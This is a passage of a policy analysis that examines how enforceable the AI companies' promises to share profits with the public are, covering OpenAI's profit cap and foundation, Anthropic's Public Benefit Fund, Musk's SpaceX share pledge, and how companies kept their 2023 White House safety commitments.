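In May OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's main safety policy. For example, the main policy commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the new one says only that the company "may" seek their input. SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it lets them decide how much to promise. They can also revise a framework, as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

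Legislators could avoid this by writing the standard themselves. For benefit-sharing, that would mean a tax, with the law fixing how much companies pay and who receives the money. A later legislature could still repeal it, and Congress could preempt a state's version.

### The instruments compared

The table also includes shares that a company has already given away, because owning them puts the recipient in a much stronger position than having a contract to receive them later.

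| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What a court could order | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post or press statement | The FTC, state attorneys general, and sometimes customers who lost money | An end to the deception, penalties, and sometimes refunds | The company, at any time |
| Securities filing | Investors who lost money, and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Compensation for investors, and penalties | The company, in its next filing |
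| Charitable pledge | The named charity, if state law treats the pledge as binding | Payment of the sum promised | The company, until the pledge binds it, and then only with the charity's consent |
| Contract with a named beneficiary | The other party, and usually the beneficiary | Damages, or less often specific performance | The parties, until the beneficiary accepts, relies on it or sues |
| Public benefit corporation's duties | Shareholders with 2% of the company, or $2 million of shares if it is listed | Usually an order about the decision, and rarely damages | The board and a majority of voting shares, unless the charter requires more |
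| Shares already transferred to an independent charity | The charity, as owner and shareholder | Return of the shares, or compensation for unfair treatment | Nobody, without the charity's consent |
| Assets held by a charity | The state attorney general, and sometimes directors or donors | Return of assets, removal of directors, or limits on how the charity spends | The charity's board within its purpose, with official oversight of larger changes |
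| Statute | Whoever the statute names, which under SB 53 is only the attorney general | Whatever the statute provides, up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 | The legislature, or Congress through federal preemption |

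## OpenAI's profit cap, its foundation and its offer of shares to the public

OpenAI first promised to share its profits with the public in 2019, when it had about 100 employees and wasn't trying to sell anything. It replaced that promise in 2025, and by 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing another with the White House. OpenAI's record is long enough to give some idea of what happens to such a promise once the company that made it becomes rich, whereas Anthropic's and SpaceX's pledges are too recent.

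### The 2019 profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn only a limited return. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above the limits would belong to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019).

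An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the stake were worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected the limits to be lower for later investors. If it succeeded, it also expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, in which case nearly all of the value would go to the nonprofit.

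The timing test gives no reason to suspect the cap. Nobody in Washington was close to taxing AI profits in 2019. OpenAI also had a more obvious reason to make the promise, since a charity that takes investors' money has to explain how it will still serve its purpose. It put the arrangement into legal documents, in which investors and employees accepted that the company's charter came before their financial stake. Only board members without such a stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

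The cap does less well on the cost test. Like the Windfall Clause, it cost investors very little at the start, because hardly anyone expects to make 100 times their money. It would become expensive only if OpenAI grew into one of the world's most valuable companies. OpenAI had also kept the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

Outsiders could not easily tell how much the cap was worth, because OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to about 620 times after ten years. An investor whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would get further each year from reaching the cap and triggering payments to the nonprofit.

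When OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, the cap was also close to costing some investors money. Fortune reported that Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion that month, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. Anyone who had invested when OpenAI was worth less than $5 billion would have been near or past the original limit of 100 times their investment, depending on how much later share sales had diluted their stake.

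### What replaced the cap

The restructuring gave investors, employees and the nonprofit ordinary shares, which have no upper limit on their value. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of them, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), announced that the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and helping society cope with AI's risks, but he gave no dates for spending it.

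The nonprofit gave up its right to all profit above the caps in exchange for the $130 billion in shares, so the shares were not a gift from OpenAI. Whether the public gained depends on how the value of the shares compares with the value of that right.

The answer depends on how much OpenAI would have owed investors and employees before the nonprofit received anything. The table uses two hypothetical totals, $1 trillion and $5 trillion, and assumes investors and employees are paid first. It excludes the warrant and any new shares OpenAI sells.

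| What OpenAI is eventually worth | Nonprofit's part if the caps total $1 trillion | Nonprofit's part if the caps total $5 trillion | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: $200 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $52 billion |
| Middle: $3 trillion | $2 trillion | Nothing | $780 billion |
| Very high: $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $45 trillion | $13 trillion |

OpenAI's new arrangement is better for the public than the old profit caps if the company does badly or moderately well, and much worse if it comes to own a large part of the world economy. The two arrangements are equally good for the public when OpenAI is worth about 1.35 times the total of the caps. That is $1.35 trillion if the caps total $1 trillion, and $6.8 trillion if they total about $5 trillion.

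The warrant narrows the gap at the top, but outsiders can't calculate by how much, because OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" without giving a number. If OpenAI issued no new shares, the warrant would start to pay once the company was worth more than about $5 trillion, which requires growth of nearly 17% a year for 15 years. To match the smaller of the two very high figures under the cap, the warrant would have to raise the foundation's holding from 26% to 90%.

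The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely the very high outcome is. Suppose the caps total $5 trillion, and the low, middle and very high outcomes have chances of 60%, 39% and 1%. The expected value to the public is then about the same for the cap ($450 billion) and the shares ($465 billion). If the middle outcome instead has a 35% chance and the very high one 5%, the cap is worth $2.25 trillion and the shares about $950 billion. The cap would also have paid out when the public was likely to need the money most, after one company had taken over much of the work that people now do for wages.

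But these figures assume that OpenAI would have kept the cap. A company worth $50 trillion would have had an enormous incentive to change it, and OpenAI did so when it was worth a hundredth as much. Shares that a charity already owns are much harder to take back. If the claim on $45 trillion had a 20% chance of surviving, it would be worth $9 trillion, less than the $13 trillion that the shares would bring.

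The public might have received less without the concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won. Not For Private Gain still considered the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" over the company's first plan. The bargaining models described earlier would predict these concessions, because OpenAI needed consent that the officials could still refuse.

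### The foundation's first year with its shares

The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for 2024, the year before the restructuring was complete, shows net assets of about $14 million. At the end of 2025, its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, with about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The 2024 figure is much lower because the tax return put no such value on the foundation's claim to future profits.

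The foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of the value of those interests, the same share as a household with $1 million giving away $250.

The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the 5% payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply to it. On assets of $167 billion, the rule would require about $8.4 billion a year, or 200 times what the foundation gave. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* how it still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring.

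Applying a full year's rule to 2025 is also unfair, because the foundation received its shares on October 28 and held them for only nine weeks of the year. Five percent a year for nine weeks comes to about $1.5 billion, which a private foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to pay. The shares were also hard to sell, because OpenAI wasn't listed on a stock exchange. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) points out that much of the foundation's wealth is on paper rather than in cash it can grant.

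The filing is better evidence of where the foundation started than of whether it will keep its promise. Nearly all the year's grants came from one program. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the program gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits for work such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans. The average grant was about $195,000. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called this "an embarrassingly small amount" given OpenAI's resources.

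It was still far more than the nonprofit had been giving. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up the for-profit arm, and that it granted $7.6 million in 2024. The fall in 2019 doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI did less for the public, since most of its researchers had moved to the new subsidiary. Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, told Beaty that tax forms don't show whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as the company intended, which he considered an equally important question.

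Some recipients were critics of OpenAI. PICO California, a network of community organizers, received $450,000 even though it belongs to a coalition that campaigns for the foundation to be more independent of the company. The grant put no limits on its advocacy beyond those that apply to any charity, and PICO planned to stay in the coalition. But during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI had subpoenaed the internal communications of several nonprofits, including coalition members, and some of them saw this as intimidation.

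### What the foundation has paid in 2026

In March 2026 the foundation announced a much larger program. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in medical research, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. News reports called this a pledge, although "expects to invest" is a weaker commitment than "will give".

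By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The foundation therefore met its target for commitments about four months early, but much of the money has not yet been paid. Research grants are normally paid over several years, so the gap isn't a warning sign by itself.

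This is the best evidence in the foundation's favor. Its new commitments in 2026 were roughly 24 times its grants in 2025, and grants on that scale seem unlikely to have happened without the restructuring. But a billion dollars is only 0.6% of its $167 billion, about an eighth of what a private foundation of the same size would have to pay out in a year.

The $25 billion commitment is much harder to check. Only part of the $1 billion counts toward it, because the commitment covers diseases and AI resilience but not jobs or community programs. Even if all of the $1 billion counted, the foundation would take about 17 years to give $25 billion at its present rate of $1 billion every eight months. A private foundation with the same assets would have to give away that much in three years. The attorneys general's terms don't set a pace for the giving either.

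In March, Taylor wrote that the foundation intended to put "substantial resources" behind the best ideas on jobs and the economy. Later in the year, its home page listed three priority programs, in life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The foundation may still be funding work on jobs, though none of the three is named for it, and people who have lost jobs to AI would want to know how much.

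#### Is it reasonable to wait?

The foundation could defend slow giving by pointing to the growth of its shares. If they rise by 20% a year, $1 billion kept for ten years becomes about $6.2 billion, which would pay for far more research. But the same argument applies every year, so it never gives the foundation a reason to start. It also fails if the shares fall. The coalition wants the foundation to diversify in case AI companies lose value. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier.

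Diversifying would mean selling OpenAI shares, and most of the people who decide this also sit on the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasts the arrangement with the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers into for-profit companies in the 1990s. The state's settlement put the insurers' charitable assets into new institutions such as the California Endowment, each with a board separate from the company's. Those boards could spend the money without worrying about the insurer's share price.

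Taylor presents the close connection as an advantage, because the foundation has more to give when OpenAI does well. Some observers compare OpenAI's foundation to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and funds medical research on a huge scale. The comparison supports Taylor's view that a charity can control a successful company and still give generously. But critics of OpenAI's arrangement say the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year, and they want OpenAI to copy these features.

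### A wealth fund for the public

The foundation gives its money to organizations. In its April 2026 policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI proposed a government-backed Public Wealth Fund that could pay individuals directly, including those who own no shares.

Senator Sanders's June bill has the same basic idea but much harsher terms. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on every "systemically important" AI company, including businesses in data centers and robotics. Companies such as Google and SpaceX, for which AI is only part of the business, could split off their other divisions to protect them from the tax.

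At the start of July the Financial Times reported that Altman had offered 5% of OpenAI to a US sovereign wealth fund, on the understanding that other AI companies would give similar stakes. The offer is described by Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*, a Ukrainian account of the newspaper's story. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives the range under discussion as 1% to 5%. The table compares the offer with the bill, using OpenAI's value of $500 billion in October 2025 and a population of 340 million:

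| | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1% to 5% of the shares | A one-time tax of 50%, paid in stock |
| Value of OpenAI's part | $5 billion to $25 billion | $250 billion |
| Value for each American | $15 to $74 | $735 |
| Other AI companies | Would have to agree | Would have to pay |
| Votes and board seats | No final terms | Yes, with power to block company decisions |

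These are the values of the shares themselves. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year, OpenAI's full 5% stake would pay each American about $3 a year. The sum would become important only if many companies joined or OpenAI's value rose enormously.

If OpenAI issued new shares to give the fund its 5%, every existing owner's stake would shrink, and the foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. The foundation, a charity that already exists to benefit the public, would then be providing about $6.5 billion of a $25 billion gift. OpenAI could compensate the foundation with extra shares, but OpenAI's investors would then bear the whole cost.

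#### Did the bill prompt the offer?

Sanders's bill can't have been the origin of the idea behind the 5% offer, although news of the offer came about a month after the bill. Altman and White House officials had by then been discussing a government stake for more than a year, according to the Free Press Journal, and OpenAI published its own plan two months before the bill. The bill may have affected the size of the offer or the decision to talk about it.

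The early start doesn't rule out a political motive. In the models of polluters, a small step taken before opponents have organized may be the cheapest way to prevent a law. Two anonymous people familiar with the matter described the donation to the Financial Times as a way to secure good relations with the administration and remove political downsides. This is unusually direct evidence about motive, although the sources' own interests are unknown. OpenAI could also want the administration's goodwill for many reasons besides stopping one senator's bill.

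OpenAI may even have helped the bill, because a senator who asks for a larger public stake in the AI industry is harder to dismiss once an AI company has said the public could reasonably own part of it. Altman discussed a wealth fund with Sanders at a meeting in Washington. There is no evidence that Sanders took his plan from OpenAI's, but OpenAI's proposal seems to have encouraged the debate about public ownership, and anyone who says it was meant to end that debate has to explain why.

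Under the formula from the first section, a certain 5% stake is worth as much as a 10% chance of a 50% stake. Counting only the value of the shares, the public would therefore lose from the offer only if it cut the chances of Sanders's bill by more than 10 percentage points. For that to happen, the bill would need more than a 10% chance of passing to begin with. Someone who values the bill's votes and board seats would set that 10-point limit lower. Someone who thinks that taking half of every large AI company would deter investment would set it higher, or want the bill to fail.

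That calculation treats the 5% as certain, which it isn't. Any formal arrangement would probably need Congress's approval, according to the Financial Times, and the offer assumes that competitors will contribute. Anthropic was reportedly not in talks about giving the government shares. President Trump confirmed that he had discussed ways in which "pieces could be given to the American public", and said he would meet AI executives, but the two sides had not agreed on final terms. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that in late October the companies had still not settled how their sharing plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

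Both conditions have honest explanations. A national fund that pays every citizen needs a government to run it, and a company that gives away 5% of its shares may find it harder to raise money than rivals that give nothing. But the conditions also let OpenAI get credit for the offer immediately while giving up shares only if Congress and its competitors act. OpenAI could remove doubt about its sincerity by transferring the shares now to an independent trust, which would hand them to a public fund once one exists.

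Government ownership could also change how officials treat the company. The administration already holds stakes in Intel, IBM and several other firms. If a public fund owned 5% of OpenAI, a strict safety rule or a higher tax on AI profits would reduce the value of its stake. At a $500 billion valuation, a rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the fund $2.5 billion. That loss is small compared with the harm a serious AI accident could do, but it would appear in the fund's accounts immediately. Sanders's plan would create the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale, although its votes and board seats would let the government demand safer behavior.

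### Two explanations of OpenAI's record

The best argument for trusting OpenAI starts in 2019, when it limited its investors' profits although no law required it to. When it later found that it could not raise enough money under that limit, it gave the nonprofit shares that are worth something even if the company is not extraordinarily successful. The foundation then hired experienced grantmakers, including Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at another funder. Building an organization that can spend billions well takes more than a year, and rushing would waste much of the money. On this view, OpenAI began talking early to the White House about shares for the public because it had always said the public should benefit.

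The best argument against trusting OpenAI is that the largest payment it promises has always been the most distant. In 2019 that was the money above the cap. In 2025 it was the warrant that can't pay out for 15 years and a $25 billion commitment without dates, and in 2026 it was a gift that needs an act of Congress. Only the cap came close to requiring a payment, and OpenAI removed it. A company that wanted to win goodwill for as little money as possible would have done much the same, including the grants, since $1 billion is a modest cost for an organization with $167 billion.

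Both explanations fit what has happened so far, partly because the foundation has had a good excuse for holding on to its shares. That excuse will weaken once OpenAI has held its own IPO, planned for 2027, and any restrictions on early sales have expired. The foundation could then sell 1% of its $140 billion in shares each year and give away $1.4 billion, without relying on new gifts or on Congress. Selling 5% a year at the same share price would cover the $25 billion commitment in under four years.

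## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and SpaceX's share promise

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, so anyone can now calculate the value of what it promised. Its Public Benefit Fund holds 846,840,960 shares, worth $70.3 billion at the IPO price of $83.

The 5% pledge that Anthropic announced on October 18, 2026, still needed stockholders' approval. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above "a set baseline", which the announcement didn't specify. A limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns would hold the shares, and none of them would go toward lobbying or political giving.

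### What the filings settled

Eight days later, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) so that it could sell shares to the public. By then it had contributed the 5%. Token Runner, a website built with Claude, compared the two documents in *Five Percent, If* (2026) and found no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing. Anthropic again reported the contribution as complete in its final prospectus of November 19, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese news report.

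Stockholders presumably approved the transfer in between, since Delaware law lets them do so in writing without a meeting, but neither account gives a date or a vote count. The condition no longer matters much, because the shares have been transferred.

The baseline turned out to be the IPO price. Anthropic measures growth by its share price, which is stricter than measuring the value of the whole company, because that value also rises whenever the company sells new shares. The price must close above a milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten days must also be above the milestone. A brief spike therefore doesn't count, and the board can't add anything before about April 2027. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 40% above the November 20 closing price of $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

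For now, Anthropic's board decides on every payment from the fund. Once the board approves rules for governing the fund, four managers will take over: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### How much the fund could grow

The growth rule in the October announcement could be read in two ways. If every step is half the baseline, or $41.50, a tenfold rise in the share price contains 18 steps, and the board could then add 36%, for a total of 41%. If each step is instead 50% above the one before, a tenfold rise contains only five steps.

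The filing supports the second reading. According to the passage that Token Runner quotes, the board may add shares "each time our share price appreciates 50% above the prior share price milestone".

| Milestone | Multiple of the IPO price | Most that Anthropic could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (IPO price) | 1 | 5% |
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% |
| $186.75 | 2.25 | 9% |
| $280.13 | 3.4 | 11% |
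| $420.19 | 5.1 | 13% |
| $630.28 | 7.6 | 15% |

The sixth milestone is a share price of $945.42, more than ten times the IPO price. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, so a tenfold rise would make it worth about $15 trillion. If the share price rose by 8% a year, it would reach the first milestone in a little over five years and ten times the IPO price in about 30.

The true percentages would be slightly lower than those in the table. Each addition would be made in new shares, which increase the total, so after five additions the fund would own about 14% of the company rather than 15%. The initial 5% stake is already closer to 4.5%, because Anthropic calculated it from the number of shares in June and has since issued roughly 1.4 billion more in the IPO and a private sale alongside it.

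Only the first contribution is certain. The board "may, in its discretion" make each of the others. After a tenfold rise, two thirds of what the fund could have received would depend on five separate board decisions.

The board would have little financial reason to refuse. An investor who bought $100 of shares at the IPO would have $150 at the first milestone, and an additional 2% for the fund would cut that to about $147. Like the Windfall Clause, the rule calls for more money when shareholders can most easily afford it.

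Anthropic compares the rule to the pay awards that technology companies often give executives, which grow as the company becomes more valuable. It says it is directing that equity to the public benefit instead. But an executive who meets the target usually has a contract and can sue if the company withholds the shares. The fund has no such contract, and because Anthropic owns it, the fund would be very unlikely to sue Anthropic.

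### Who owns the shares now?

Anthropic gave the 5% to the fund, a company it wholly owns. For accounting purposes, the shares don't count as outstanding while the fund holds them. If the fund never paid anything out, Anthropic's other shareholders would be no worse off than if the fund didn't exist. Anthropic could presumably take the shares back, unless the governance rules it has yet to publish prevent this.

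On the cost test, the fund therefore belongs with Google's 3 million shares, because in both cases the company has set shares aside but not given them away. Mittendorf, the accounting professor, called the October announcement more an intention than an act. Anthropic has since moved the shares, but only to a place it controls, so most of his criticism still applies.

Nothing requires the fund to spend at any particular pace, whereas a private foundation with $70.3 billion would have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year. The fund could raise that much by selling about 42 million shares at the IPO price, less than a twentieth of the number investors bought in the IPO. The market could easily absorb that, so the fund's size doesn't justify slow giving.

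#### The case for flexibility

Anthropic wanted the flexibility of an LLC, the form that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also chose, and that flexibility could be useful. The company mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations". Its main example of a problem the fund might address is AI's effect on jobs. Nobody knows which workers will lose their jobs, or when, so if Anthropic fixed the fund's recipients in 2026, it might well choose the wrong ones. An LLC could wait and then pay people who had lost their jobs directly.

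Under this arrangement, Anthropic also can't claim a tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, Pollard and Grantham-Philips report. A company that mainly wanted a tax break would have chosen a different arrangement.

Critics worry about what the public loses in return, since an LLC has to disclose less than a foundation. Mittendorf told the same reporters that unconventional giving puts companies in a "gray area" because it is unclear how the public benefits. If the fund paid for a retraining program that taught people to use Claude, some of them would find work and Anthropic would gain customers. If the fund were a foundation, outsiders could at least see from its public tax return how much the program cost and who received the money.

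The need for flexibility explains why the fund isn't a charity, but not why Anthropic has to own it. An LLC can have an independent owner, a minimum yearly payout and a rule against returning the shares, and still be free to pay individuals. Anthropic may still adopt some of these terms. It has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend on rules for $70 billion.

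The choice of managers is less encouraging, because three of the four are co-founders of the company. The fourth, Shah, is well qualified. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to expand access to health care in poorer countries, and was previously a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. But his trust is supposed to oversee Anthropic, and he will be working with its top executives to decide how to spend the company's money. Buchanan, of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, advised the company to support existing effective nonprofits. He warned it against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons, who assumed that their professional expertise would make them wise philanthropists.

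Outsiders will have one way to check on the fund even if it publishes very little. Shares that the fund gives to a charity or sells start to count as outstanding, and Anthropic has to report its share count to investors every quarter. If Anthropic never reports shares leaving the fund, the fund hasn't given any away or sold any to pay for its work.

#### The promise about politics

American charities can't support candidates for office, but LLCs can. Because Anthropic chose an LLC, its promise of no political giving stands in for a restriction that a charity would face by law. Token Runner notes that the promise appears in the announcement but not in the S-1. The promise also covers only the shares in the fund. Anthropic still gives other money to political causes, and it described its donation to Public First Action as one way of drawing attention to the debate over AI policy.

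### Is a fifth of the company going to the public?

Anthropic also said in October that "roughly 20% of Anthropic shares will be dedicated to the public good". The fund is only a quarter of that. The rest comes from promises by the co-founders and employees, and from shares the company adds to employees' donations. These arrangements predate the fund.

Anthropic didn't say how much each part contributes, but the filings allow a rough estimate. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, or about 1.3 billion shares, which is about 8% of the company. That leaves about 7% for the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares.

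| Part of the 20% | Rough size | Value at the IPO price | Who can still withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $70 billion | Probably Anthropic, as the fund's owner |
| Co-founders' pledges | 8% | $112 billion | Each co-founder |
| Employees' pledges and matching shares | 7% | $100 billion | Nobody, for shares that charities already have |

The largest part, the co-founders' pledges, is also the easiest to withdraw. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that these pledges are voluntary, revocable and not legally binding, 日本時事新聞 reports. Their timing, amount and recipients depend on each founder's circumstances, taxes and the market. Telling the public that the shares "will be dedicated" to its benefit is hard to reconcile with telling investors that the founders may change their minds.

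The wording of the founders' promise also varies. In June, Fortune described it as 80% of their wealth, while in October Anthropic called it 80% of their equity holdings. The two amounts are almost the same for a founder who owns little besides Anthropic shares. But unless the pledge counts the shares held at the start, a founder could sell half of them, give away 80% of the rest, and claim to have kept the October version.

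Anthropic's matching program has the best record of delivery. When an employee pledges shares to charity, the company issues more shares to match them, and about half of employees take part. The program cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses in that period. A company has to record such an expense when it gives up something of value.

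Anthropic issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first three months of 2026 and another 28 million after the end of September. Together these shares are worth $4.9 billion, about a third of 1% of the company. If they went to outside charities, as matching gifts normally do, Anthropic can't take back that part of the 20%. Matching shares from other periods and employees' own completed gifts would add to that part, but most of the 20% is still a promise.

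The difference matters for the timing test because Sanders's bill, which would take half of the company for the public, was before Congress when Anthropic made its announcement. A legislator who has read that a fifth of Anthropic is already going to the public may see less need for such a law than one who has read that the company has set aside 5% under its own control. The fund's shares also have no vote, unlike those the bill would take.

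The founders' pledges deserve some credit on the same test. According to Anthropic, the founders made them when they started the company, years before anyone in Congress proposed taking its shares, so the pledges could hardly have been a response to Sanders.

### Who controls Anthropic?

The board decides whether the fund grows and, for now, where its money goes, so the fund's prospects depend on who chooses the board. Two groups have shared the power to choose it since the listing.

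The co-founders jointly own an LLC that holds one special share. The share carries no right to profits but has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Shareholders elect three of the seven directors in that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through a separate right, although one of those seats needs additional approval, according to Zinner.

Owners of ordinary shares, including IPO investors and the co-founders, hold the remaining 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares have no general vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company", a status that exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors.

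The founders keep the special share's votes even if they sell or give away nearly all their ordinary shares. A founder who kept the 80% promise would still have 48 million shares, worth about $4 billion at the IPO price, and the same say over the special share. Keeping the promise would cost the founders a great deal of money, but they would keep their majority of the general vote, which makes the promise more believable. The special share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the LLC for 90 days. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the other shareholders.

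The trust is the closest thing the public has to a representative. Anthropic designed it as an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Besides Shah, its members are Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic published its prospectus. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

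If the share price passed a milestone and the board refused to add to the fund, the trust could replace most of the directors. But nobody outside Anthropic can make the trust act. The public can't elect or remove the trustees, and the directors they choose must weigh shareholders' interests too.

The founders can also get rid of the trust, although accounts differ on how. NPR reported that all seven would have to agree and win a majority of the shareholders' votes. If their own 50.1% counted toward that majority, the vote would add no protection. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the co-founders have a special class of shares with votes only on certain matters, and overruling the trust may be one of them. Employees would then be a real check, since many joined because of the company's stated mission, though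 they also own a lot of its stock.

This arrangement protects the fund from ordinary investors. If shareholders wanted Anthropic to stop giving shares away, the founders and the trust could ignore them, whereas shareholders in an ordinary listed company could vote out the directors. But the fund's critics would be just as powerless if the founders and the trust decided to give less, or later, than the public expected.

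### Musk's promise to American children

On October 19, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk promised to donate some SpaceX shares. The National reported the promise as one share for every child in America in 2027. The timing suggests that he was responding to Anthropic at least as much as to Sanders, though Sanders's bill would also target SpaceX's AI business.

SpaceX's promise is easier to check than Anthropic's. It has a deadline and a clear group of recipients, so every family will know by the end of 2027 whether a share has arrived. It also avoids the problem Larks saw in the Windfall Clause, because a donor who gives every child the same amount can't use the money to reward favorite causes.

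Its cost is less clear. The United States has about 73 million people under 18, so the gift would cost about $7.3 billion for every $100 of SpaceX's share price. But if SpaceX split each of its shares into ten before the gift, Musk could keep his literal promise at a tenth of the cost. If he gave his own shares, he would bear the whole cost, but if SpaceX issued new ones, all its shareholders would bear it.

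The promise would be hard to enforce because it is a promised gift with no named charity as recipient. Musk has also tended to avoid traditional philanthropy, so he has less of a record to judge by than the founders of most large foundations.

A serious plan would need a lot of preparation. Children generally can't manage their own brokerage accounts, so an adult or trustee would have to hold each share. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a child and when the shares can be sold. With 73 million accounts to open or match, this work would have to start well before the end of 2027. A bank agreeing to hold the shares, or a filing showing whose shares they are, would be much better evidence of a serious plan than another announcement.

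## How AI companies have kept their safety promises

Most benefit-sharing pledges are too new to judge by results. The same frontier developers have been making safety pledges since at least 2023, so those pledges provide the longest record of whether they keep their promises.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

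In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For model weights, for example, they looked for cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Two of the researchers scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

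In the published version, Wang and colleagues put the average score at 54%. The table gives the results for some of the companies:

| Company | All 30 indicators | Model weight security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 54% | 17% |

Companies did best on promises that also helped their business. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and none of the 16 met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

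Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights. Some of these zeros mean little, because several of these companies mostly use other companies' models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. A company with excellent security might also have scored zero because it kept the details private to avoid helping thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

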